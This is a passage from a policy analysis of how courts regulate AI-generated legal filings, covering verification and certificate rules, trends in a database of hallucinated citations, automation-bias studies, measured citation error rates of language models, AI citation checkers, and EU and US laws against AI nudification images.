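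Other courts have taken much the same approach. Connecticut's judges require filers to verify AI-produced evidence as well as citations, and Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that those who don't may lose their case. According to Black's *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule* (2026), New York's statewide rule, Part 161, also requires people who plan to use AI to understand what it can and cannot do. That is good advice but a weak legal requirement, because a court can look up a citation much more easily than it can establish what someone understood about a chatbot.

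A verification rule specifies exactly which habit is dangerous. But the duty usually starts when someone uses AI, so it could miss lawyers like those in the California insurance case, who did not know that an AI tool had produced their outline.

### Requiring a signed certificate

Judge Nina Wang of the federal court in Colorado requires a certificate on every filing, whether or not anyone used AI. Her *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2025) requires everyone who helped draft the filing to sign the certificate. If they used AI, they certify that a human reviewed the AI's language for accuracy, even if it was later edited, and that every citation refers to a real authority. The judge may strike a filing without a proper certificate but will let the party file it again.

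Collecting every drafter's signature would have helped in the California case. The lawyer who made the outline would probably have counted as a drafter, so the second firm would have learned about the AI before filing.

Requiring a certificate with every filing mostly takes time from people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a court receives 1,000 filings, two people draft each one, and each person spends five minutes on the certificate, for a total of about 167 hours. If ten of the filings would have contained invented cases and the certificates prevent two of those, they take about 83 hours for each bad filing prevented. These numbers are made up, but any certificate required on every filing has this problem when bad filings are rare. Judge Olvera in southern Texas reduces the time spent by asking for only one certificate, at the start of a case, according to Yeary's (2026) survey of court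 orders. But a promise made months before anyone writes the brief is presumably a weaker reminder to check it.

The Tenth Circuit, which hears appeals from Colorado and five other western states, has now adopted a certificate too. InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026) summarises a Reuters report on the September proposal, which would make the Tenth Circuit the first of the 13 federal appeals courts with its own AI rule. Anyone who used AI to prepare a document would certify that a human had checked the existence of the authorities, the accuracy of the quotations, and the reliability of the citations and legal analysis. The court's clerk acknowledged that lawyers already have to check their filings, but said the court kept seeing AI-generated material that nobody had checked.

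Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that the 10th Circuit posted its final rule in November 2026, requiring human verification of all cited authorities and quotations. From January 2027, if someone breaches the rule, the court can refuse to consider the affected issue, strike the document, or decide or dismiss the appeal. It can also fine the offender or make them pay some of the other side's legal fees. Several of these penalties would hurt the client more than the lawyer who failed to check.

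The Fifth and Tenth Circuits agree that the duty to check already exists, but disagree about whether filers need to sign a separate certificate promising to perform it. A certificate makes filers think about the citations just before filing, and makes it hard for them to plead ignorance if it is false. But a busy lawyer who files a brief without reading the cases may well sign the certificate without reading it. Neither court had evidence of how often this happens.

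Some judges ask for more than a promise to verify. Judge Cronan in New York wants filers to describe in detail how they verified the authorities and facts that an AI tool supplied. This helps with a problem in De Chiara and colleagues' model, where a rule that rewards checking works only if a court can tell that the check took place. It also takes more time, and a firm could soon paste a standard paragraph into every brief.

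Certificates also create disputes. Mealey's *Pro Se Plaintiffs' Failure To Comply With AI Certifications Nets Different Results* (2025) compares two cases in which people representing themselves left out the required certificate. A Georgia court struck the motion and asked about citations that might be invented, while a North Carolina court refused to strike one. Ropes & Gray explain that the North Carolina plaintiffs had used AI only to translate parts of their motion into English. When the government tried to have the motion thrown out, the judge replied that the certificate existed to protect the court from false citations, not to help opponents defeat otherwise valid filings. A drafter can avoid such disputes by giving people a few days to supply a missing certificate.

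### Requiring disclosure

A disclosure rule requires filers to say only whether they used AI. In the Northern District of Texas, anyone who prepares a brief with generative AI must disclose this on the first page, and the judge can ask which parts the AI wrote. Yeary describes a more demanding rule from Magistrate Judge Kang in California, who requires parties to identify the AI tools they used and keep records of the text those tools drafted. Parties must also keep all their prompts to show that they protected confidential information.

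Disclosure takes little effort and can help a judge or opponent decide which briefs to check first, but it does not require anyone to check anything. It is also least reliable for the people it most needs to reach. The lawyer in *Fletcher* did not mention AI even when the court first asked how she had verified her brief, and the lawyer in *Farris* revealed using it by accident in a file name.

Hay's objection that the label will lose its meaning once most lawyers use AI is getting stronger as research and word-processing products add AI features. *Do We Really Need GenAI Standing Orders* (2023) raised a related complaint, that some orders also covered AI uses that never produce text for the final document. Disclosure may also discourage useful work if lawyers expect judges to distrust any brief with the label. Yeary advises litigators to read their opponents' AI certificates carefully because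 they can provide grounds for challenging a filing. This gives litigators a reason to look for errors, but also to argue about paperwork when the filing has none.

### Restricting the tool

A few courts control the tool instead. Since June 2024 the Western District of North Carolina has required filers to certify that nobody used AI in the research for a filing. The court exempts AI built into the standard research services Westlaw, Lexis, FastCase and Bloomberg, as Ropes & Gray report. A lawyer or paralegal must still check every statement and citation.

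The exception assumes that the established services are safe enough. *Farris* gives reason to doubt this, because the invented quotations came from a Westlaw product. Vaquill AI found that of 117 American cases in Charlotin's database that involved a lawyer and named a tool, roughly 30 to 40 named one sold to lawyers, and about 57 named ChatGPT or its models. These figures show that a list of approved brands cannot replace checking. The North Carolina court evidently realised this, since it kept the duty to check. The figures can't show which kind of tool is more accurate, because nobody knows how many lawyers use each without trouble, and in most cases the court did not identify the tool.

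Two federal judges in Ohio ban the use of AI to prepare filings but exempt some familiar products. The Northern District of Ohio's *Court’s Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI* exempts information from legal search engines and from internet search engines such as Google and Bing. Search engines now show AI-generated answers. An English prosecutor cited an invented case in the High Court, and The Guardian, as quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), understood that it came from an AI answer in an internet search. The Northern District order would probably have allowed the same search. The other judge's order also exempts Microsoft's office products, which now include an AI assistant.

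A restriction can still be reasonable if the court lets people argue for better tools. Judge Kacsmaryk in Texas considers generative AI unsuitable for legal briefs, but under his order, anyone who thinks a platform is accurate enough can ask for permission to use it and explain why. This is a rough form of tool qualification. For it to work, he would need to specify what evidence he would accept, as the aviation standard does, and suppliers would need to publish their tools' error rates for drafting briefs.

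### Definitions that age

Any rule that applies only to AI has to define AI, and courts often do this by naming products. The Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel's *In re: Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Submissions* (2025) gives "Google Bard" as an example, although Google had renamed it Gemini 19 months earlier. An old name does little harm on its own, but the order also bases its restrictions on what the tools can do "in their current state" and sets no date for checking whether the tools have changed.

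Broad definitions take longer to go out of date but cover too much. The Illinois 19th Judicial Circuit Court's *Standing Order Regarding Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers any technology that simulates human intelligence, including systems that generate recommendations or predictions, which could include next-word suggestions in email. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* covers any AI that generates content or data in response to a prompt or query, which arguably describes an ordinary search engine. A lawyer who applies such a definition literally will disclose or certify AI use in nearly every document.

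Courts also treat the same products differently. In Texas, the Denton County District Courts' *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the AI research features of Lexis and Westlaw as generative AI, while North Carolina's federal court exempts AI inside those services. A lawyer with cases in both places therefore needs a different procedure in each court when using the same tool.

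The table applies the main types of rule to the same lawyer in three situations.

| Rule | She used no AI | A colleague gave her AI material without telling her | She cites a real decision with an invented quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General duty** (Rule 11) | No extra work | Covers her if a reasonable inquiry would have found the error | Usually covered, sometimes under other court powers |
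| **Duty for any source** (Florida) | No extra work if she already checks citations | Covers her | Probably covered |
| **Duty to verify AI output** (Eastern District of Texas) | No extra work | She may think the rule does not apply | Covered if she used AI |
| **Certificate on every filing** (Judge Wang) | Every drafter must sign | The colleague must sign too | Covered if AI wrote the language |
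| **Disclosure alone** (Northern District of Texas) | No extra work | She does not know there is anything to disclose | Not covered |
| **Restriction and certificate** (Western District of North Carolina) | Certificate with every filing | Her certificate is wrong, but somebody must still check the citations | Covered |

Florida's wording works best here because it covers lawyers who did not know about the AI and adds almost no work for those who already check their citations. A court that follows Florida should probably also give people without lawyers a plain warning about chatbots, though the warning need not be part of the rule.

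### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started his database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations in court were a real problem. He includes a decision if the court discussed AI use more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. He also includes a few cases in which nobody confirmed the AI use. He does not count false citations that no court noticed. Many of the decisions in the database ended in a warning or no penalty.

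By 23 November 2026 the database held 2,334 cases, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The numbers for 2026 have been falling:

| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to 23 November | 117 |

Over a longer period, recorded cases involving American lawyers have risen sharply. Vaquill AI downloaded the database and counted 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. The daily rate so far in 2026 is more than twice the rate in 2025.

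Both trends can be real. The quarterly counts add up to 1,390, which leaves only 944 cases from all the years before 2026. Cases therefore seem to have risen steeply until early 2026 and then fallen, while staying well above their 2025 level. But Vaquill's count doesn't split the lawyers' cases by quarter, so the decline could be entirely among people representing themselves, who account for 885 of the 1,492 American cases in the same download.

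### How much of the fall is late recording

Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, so he adds many of them some time after the decision. The database held 2,184 cases on 10 October and grew by 150 over the next six weeks. Only 117 cases in the whole database date from October or November, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions.

If all 33 belonged to the third quarter, its count rose by almost a tenth in six weeks and may rise further. The third quarter would need 86 more cases to match the first, which seems like a lot, especially since late entries are arriving for the first quarter too. The fourth-quarter figure is much less reliable, because Charlotin has had the least time to find the newest decisions. At the same pace, it would reach about 200 by the end of December, roughly half the third quarter's total.

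Changes in legal databases can also affect the count. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how a librarian's automatic alert for these cases stopped working because Westlaw had changed the wording of its warning about fake citations. The cases would have seemed to disappear to a researcher who did not notice the change.

A separate British list doesn't show a fall. The barrister Matthew Lee had listed 76 confirmed or suspected cases by 3 September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 eight weeks later (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). These are the dates Lee published the totals, so some of the 24 added cases may be older. The British trend could also lag the American one.

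### Better tools, more careful people or subtler mistakes

Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, and calls hallucinations "mostly a technical issue". He also thinks the total is small, all things considered. He built an automated citation checker and offers demonstrations of it, so he has no obvious interest in playing down the problem. If lawyers used AI more during 2026, as seems likely, errors per AI-assisted filing fell by more than the count suggests. Better AI tools could also make people less careful, since in De Chiara and colleagues' model a user stops checking once the tool is accurate enough.

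Henderson reports that Charlotin gives greater awareness some of the credit. But the timing is hard to explain by awareness, because *Mata* was international news in 2023 and cases multiplied for more than two years afterwards. In February 2026 Elrod complained that news stories, training courses and warnings from judges had not stopped the increase. People may need to hear about colleagues getting in trouble many times before they change their habits, but that is only a guess.

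Penalties have the same timing problem, and we would need evidence about enforcement to know whether they deter anyone. New rules can explain little of the fall, because the Tenth Circuit's rule has not taken effect and Florida's covers one state and began in mid-June.

The remaining possibility is that the errors have become harder to see. Elrod wrote that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements attributed to real cases. Calvert (2026) made a similar point in July in *A Ceaseless Struggle*. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* adds that a quick skim may not reveal that a real case has been cited for the wrong point, because the case may concern a related area of law.

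Charlotin's database would probably miss much of such a shift. In an early copy, Charlotin recorded invented material in 47 of 50 decisions dated 13 to 26 January 2026, and only false quotations or misstatements in the other three. Either subtle errors still rarely occurred without invented material, or judges mostly noticed the invented cases. Judges may also have become so used to AI errors that they mention some only in passing, which would keep those cases out of the database.

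If errors became subtler, a rule that every citation must exist would become less useful just as more people obeyed it. Oregon's Court of Appeals has already gone beyond such a rule. EDRM's *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (2026) quotes the court's view that generating a brief with AI and then merely checking the citations "bears no resemblance to the competent practice of law". Although this is a defensible standard for lawyers, it is hard to apply as a rule, because a judge can see that a quotation is false but not how much thought went into an argument.

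### Data that would separate the explanations

Some of the work needs only the existing database. Saved copies from different dates would show how many cases Charlotin had found 60 days after each quarter ended, so the quarters could be compared fairly. Counting lawyers separately from people without lawyers would also help, because awareness and professional penalties should affect lawyers most, while better models should help everyone who uses them. A fall of similar size in both groups, and in courts with and without new rules, would support Charlotin's explanation.

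The database can't reveal errors that nobody caught. To find those, researchers would have to draw a random sample of filings every quarter and check whether each authority exists, whether the quotations are accurate and whether the decision supports the point. They would need to include briefs from before ChatGPT, because lawyers misquoted cases long before chatbots existed. They would also need to know which filers used AI and which version of which tool. Courts rarely record this now, which is perhaps the best argument for requiring some disclosure, at least to researchers.

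The sample might have to be large. If one filing in 500 contains an invented case, 2,000 filings would yield about four, and a fall to two could easily be due to chance. With 20,000 filings, a fall from 40 to 20 would be fairly convincing, and software could do most of the searching. Checking whether the cited decisions support the claims made takes a trained reader far longer, so researchers could check only a much smaller sample. That may be enough if those errors are as common as judges now suspect.

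## Testing whether users can do the checking

Courts can order lawyers to verify AI output, but the order prevents errors only if the people who check can find them. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules requiring human oversight wrongly assume people can supervise algorithms. He thinks such rules also let an agency adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid blame by pointing to the official who supervises it. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that people can supervise an algorithm before adopting it.

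Green writes about government decisions, where often nobody can look up the right answer, whereas a lawyer can check whether a case exists. How strongly his argument counts against an output duty therefore depends on the kind of error and on what people do when a usually helpful tool is wrong.

### What professionals do with wrong advice

*Black Box Warning* traces research on automation bias to aviation studies in which people with automated cues made less effort to look for other information. In the best-known medical experiment, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced radiologists' from 82.3%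 to 45.5%.

Newer trials use language models. In 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, and the doctors could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received unaltered advice, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the adjusted difference came entirely from the three altered cases, the second group scored about 28 points lower than the first on those cases.

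The doctors did not have to use the advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The trial shows that the course was not enough, but it cannot show whether the course helped, because both groups took it.

A lawyer's check usually involves reading a source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a similar check with 46 doctors who worked in dermatology, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

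In 48 of the decisions, the doctor was right at first and the system was wrong. When none of the passages seemed to support the system's answer, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one passage seemed to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomize how supportive the passages looked. But the result suggests that making users open the source may not be enough. A lawyer who opens a real court decision and finds that it concerns the right area of law may become more confident in a wrong claim.

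Two studies of pathologists found less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and adopting its error clearly did harm in only 12 of them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting mistakes larger.

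The studies disagree less than they seem to, because their percentages use different totals. The dermatology doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 23 of 736 decisions, about 3%, mostly because the system was usually right. When the doctors were initially right and the system was wrong, they gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases, about 35%. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system should care most about the 3%, but someone drafting an output duty should care more about the 35%, because the duty exists for cases where the tool is wrong.

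However, users who agree with wrong AI advice would sometimes have made the same mistake without it, so agreement isn't always automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors' diagnoses matched wrong AI suggestions in 56.9% of cases when they could see the suggestions and in 40.4% when they could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some cases lead people and AI to the same wrong answer, and a human check adds little in those cases even if the person concentrates.

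### Training and design

There is little good evidence that showing people why an AI reached its conclusion helps them catch its mistakes. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this effect.

Making people decide before they see the AI's answer is more promising. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence that this order reduces reliance on wrong advice, but the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first and still often deferred to the AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which doctors with AI advice did better than doctors with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Neither order clearly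 did better than the AI alone. The method also suits diagnosis better than drafting, because a lawyer who did all her own research before reading the chatbot's draft would lose much of the time the chatbot was supposed to save.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, wants the law to require organisations to train people on examples of the tool failing, and to add steps that slow down their decisions. In one design, judges would enter their reasoning before seeing a computer's risk score. These proposals are sensible, but Htin offers no trial showing how many more errors people would catch.

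Making the check easier may be the most useful change. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI tool more as its output becomes harder to corroborate. Finding a case in a database takes minutes and gives a fairly clear answer, unlike judging a diagnosis, which takes expertise and leaves room for doubt. None of the medical trials measured how well people do this kind of lookup, so their results probably overstate how hard it is to check for invented citations.

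### How often ChatGPT invents citations

Whether checking works also depends on how many errors users have to catch. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) of Princeton University gave the same 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each had been the default model for free ChatGPT users. The prompts asked for legal documents like those in which courts had found invented cases.

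The models produced more than 8,000 citations, which the researchers looked up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist, or if the case name and the reference belonged to different cases. They did not count misquotations or real cases cited for the wrong point, so the true error rates were higher.

The early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, hallucinated 1.23%, but GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57%. The newer models also cited more cases per document than GPT-3.5 did, and less famous ones. This can improve the argument, but it gives the lawyer more citations to check and makes each one harder to check.

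### The brief with 30 citations

Suppose a lawyer's brief has 30 citations, each with an independent chance *e* of being hallucinated, and the lawyer catches a share *c* of the hallucinations. The chance that at least one remains in the filed brief is 1 − (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))³⁰.

| Chance that a citation is hallucinated | Briefs with at least one, no check | Briefs with at least one, reader catches 80% |
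|---|---|---|
| 25% (early GPT-3.5) | Over 99% | 79% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 87% | 33% |
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o) | 31% | 7% |
| 1% | 26% | 6% |
| 0.2% | 6% | 1% |

If a lawyer uses GPT-5.1 and catches 80% of its errors, she files a faulty brief slightly more often than a lawyer who uses the best GPT-4o model and checks nothing. To do as well as an unchecked tool with a 1% error rate, she would have to catch about 85% of the errors. To reduce faulty briefs to 5%, she would have to catch 97%. She could do that by looking up every citation, but almost certainly not by reading the draft for anything that seems odd.

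Real errors probably cluster, because a model with no good authority to cite for a point may invent several cases at once. The errors would then fall in fewer briefs, with more in each.

### Newer models

GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, and later models seem to be better. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that GPT-5.5 Instant, the newer default model, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on OpenAI's own test of high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. That figure covers claims of all kinds, so it cannot go directly into the table.

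*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) is the best recent measurement of invented legal citations. It tested models on questions drawn from Thai court decisions. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of statutes and invented none. GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of the sections it cited, and GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9%. At GLM 5.3 Flash's rate, a brief with 30 citations would almost always contain an invented one. A rule that treats all AI products as equally reliable therefore ignores large differences in how much checking they need.

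These rates may not hold for American case law. Thailand's statutes are a numbered list that a model can largely learn, while American courts have decided millions of cases, many of them obscure. Nobody seems to have repeated the Princeton test on the models that lawyers use now.

### Can software do the checking?

Liu and colleagues also tested whether an AI *agent*, a model that can search databases and read documents over many steps, can find the errors. They took excerpts from appeal briefs that lawyers had filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were common, and planted errors in half of them. They also had the agent check 300 statements by language models about what real cases had decided.

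| Planted error | Share caught by the GPT-5 agent |
|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% |
| Name and reference belong to different cases | 100% |
| One or two words changed in a quotation | 95.2% |
| Decision does not support the claim | 83.2% |
| Wrong page reference | 52.8% |

In an earlier version of the test, the agent caught only 18.2% of the wrong page references. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, blamed this on a lack of access to official page numbers, which free databases often leave out. In the later version, about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved still had no usable text or no page numbers.

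The agent also raised many false alarms. Only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. At that rate, a brief with 30 citations would produce very roughly nine false alarms. Checking just the flagged citations would still save the lawyer time, but she would have to trust the software about the rest. She would then be using the checker without verifying its output, which is when aviation rules require tool qualification.

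Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's own agent software, had the opposite weakness. It caught only 62.8% of the errors, against 84.4% for GPT-5, and almost none of the wrong page references, though about 76% of its alarms were right. Both models now have successors, which may well do better, but even a better model cannot check a reference to a page missing from its database.

Missing records can also make real cases look fake. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them as fake, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%. A court that uses such software should therefore respond to "not found" by asking the lawyer for a copy of the decision, which she can easily supply if it exists.

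Checking whether a decision supports a claim is harder to automate. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) showed models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several statements described what a cited case had decided. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, none of the statements was right, and the models had the option of answering that way. Six generative models, which write text, still chose a statement in 38% to 86% of those questions. The number of wrong citations halved when Demir accepted the best generative model's answer only if a second, differently designed model agreed. Demir gave the generative models little time to reason, so they can probably do better than these figures suggest.

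### Who has access to the sources

In Canada, a non-profit called CanLII publishes most court decisions for free. Liu and colleagues quote a Canadian tribunal that said checking a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII". The United States has no equally complete free source. Commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search, according to a law library that Liu and colleagues cite. At that price, looking up 30 citations would cost $3,000, although a subscription would make each search cheaper.

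Many of the lawyers whom courts catch have few resources. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 in which a lawyer's filing contained suspected AI errors. Half of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices, and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. Small firms also make up most of the profession, so these figures don't prove that they make more mistakes. But a duty that only a large firm with a research department could perform would poorly suit the lawyers most often caught breaking it, and people without lawyers have even less access to research resources.

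### Outputs that a machine can check

Mathematics shows how reliable a good check can be. In October 2026 OpenAI posted hundreds of mathematical papers written by an AI model. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45% came with code that a computer can check. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so the accepted proofs would be sound even if the AI model were wrong most of the time. A mathematician who relies on such a proof has to check that the formal statement means what the paper says it means, but she doesn't have to follow the argument.

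Software is a less complete example. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub used AI agents to rebuild one of its products as more than 800,000 lines of code, with one engineer driving most of the work. Reading it all at 400 lines an hour would take him 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, so he has to rely on tests. Tests show only that the program behaves correctly in the situations somebody thought to test, although in a rewrite engineers can also run the old program beside the new one and compare the results. He could comply with a duty to test the code and keep the results, but not with a duty to "review all AI-generated code".

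Software is much worse at noticing what is missing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. In all seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would probably be numerous if a journal acted on everything the systems flagged.

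People who cannot see the original material are no better than AI checkers at finding omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors reviewed clinical notes without the source document and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. The best AI checkers in the paper caught 25% to 37%.

The Thai study suggests that in law, too, models will still omit relevant material after they stop inventing it. Even with a search tool, the leading models left out 12% to 31% of the statute sections that the court had relied on.

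### Conditions that a drafter can check

Before imposing a duty to verify, a drafter can ask whether five conditions hold for each type of error. The table applies them to American court filings.

| Condition | How to test it | Invented case | Omitted case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An independent source of truth** | Name a record that settles the question and that the tool did not produce | Court records | None, short of repeating the research |
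| **Access** | Ask users without subscriptions to find ten real examples | Incomplete in free databases | Incomplete in free databases |
| **Time** | Time users on real drafts | About five minutes per citation | May cancel the time the tool saved |
| **Skill** | Plant errors and count how many users catch | Most people can compare a name and a reference | Needs a trained researcher |
| **Errors common enough to keep attention** | Measure the tool's error rate on the task | Rare with the best models | Still fairly common in the Thai test |

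The source used to check a claim has to be the right version as well as independent. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that about half of 156,650 Thai court decisions cite law that has since changed. Someone who checks a claim about a 2014 dispute against today's statute can replace a correct statement with a wrong one.

Training also can't enable users to check every output. Htin points out that hospitals may buy an AI tool because it detects patterns in scans that no doctor can see. A doctor can't verify such a finding by rereading the scan. She could order another test, such as a biopsy, but if none exists, a duty to verify would only determine who is blamed.

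The attention condition gets harder to meet as tools improve. At an error rate of 0.2%, a lawyer who files one 30-citation brief a month would come across an invented case about once every 17 months. Few people would keep checking carefully for that long without finding anything, and past some level of accuracy the check is no longer worth the time. If the harm is serious enough to justify checking, a firm can have software look up the citations, or plant a few false ones in internal drafts and remove them before filing. Planting errors would keep reviewers alert and let the firm measure how many they catch.

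A court or professional body could run the same exercise before it adopts a rule, which would supply the evidence that Green wants from government agencies. It could give 50 volunteer lawyers briefs with planted errors, along with their usual databases and the time they normally have, and count the errors they find. If they caught nearly all the invented cases but only half of the misused ones, a duty covering both would still make lawyers answer for every error, but they would miss half of the misused cases.

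## Writing controls on the tool: bans, licences and certification

If a test like that showed that lawyers missed half of the misused cases, a court or legislature might decide to regulate the tool instead. The strictest control is a ban. Less strict controls include barring the tool from the most critical work, approving it for one stated purpose, or letting the government examine it before release.

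### Banning a tool: nudification apps

A "nudification" app turns an ordinary photo of someone into a realistic nude or sexual image. The harm comes from the app producing what the user asked for, so a duty to verify the output would be useless. Bans on these apps are the clearest recent example of how to draft a ban on an AI tool. Other laws punish users for the same images.

Until recently, EU law dealt with such images only indirectly, as breaches of privacy and transparency rules. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the ban, told Euronews (2026) that this had left a perceived gap. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue that the older rules failed because they applied only after the harm was done and relied on victims to find and report the images. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European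 Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. The link was often indirect, and they found manipulated images still online for only eight of the 50.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. A supplier breaks it in either of two cases:

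1. The system's intended purpose is to produce such material.
2. Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the supplier lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Users break it only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. The table applies the rule to four situations.

| Situation | Supplier | User |
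|---|---|---|
| An app sold for undressing people in photos, used on a colleague's photo | Breach | Breach |
| An image editor with no filters that undresses people on request, used only to change a background | Breach | No breach |
| An image editor with up-to-date filters, which a user tricks | Probably no breach, if the supplier corrects misuse it learns about | Breach |
| The same editor, which produces a nude image by accident | Probably no breach | No breach |

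The second case makes the ban work more like a safety standard for every image generator. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce the chance of them. This wording lets the standard rise as filters improve, without a new law. But it sets no maximum failure rate, so suppliers cannot be sure how many failures are allowed. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* invites comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so suppliers face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover before the guidance is final.

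Consent is the hardest part of the rule to test. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. Their main safeguard seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent, by ticking a box or in a pop-up. The regulation's preamble calls for reliably collecting and demonstrating the depicted person's consent, which a box ticked by whoever uploads the photo does not do.

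To avoid undressing a real person, the testers uploaded an AI-generated photo to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, and eight began to undress it without payment. But the ban protects only identifiable people, so the results do not prove a breach. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators a full view of how the sites process photos, or a legal way to test them with real images that people donate. The regulation already allows legitimate testing for child abuse material where national law provides a defence. Before a ban takes effect, its drafters should decide how an inspector can lawfully test the tool.

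### Punishing users for the same images

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI forgeries. In April 2026 an Ohio man, James Strahler, became, prosecutors believe, the first person convicted under it. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio reports in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* that he harassed at least six women for about six months, partly with AI-generated images, and sent one victim's co-workers a fake pornographic video of her. He also posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse.

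Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone, so banning one app would hardly have slowed him down. A law aimed at the user applied whichever tool he chose, but it stopped him only after months of harm. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) cites experts who warn that such prosecutions are getting harder.

England now uses both approaches. According to Digital Policy Alert, it has been a crime since 6 February 2026 to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to make one. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) reports that the government brought these offences into force after a controversy over sexualised images from Grok, the AI tool on the social network X.

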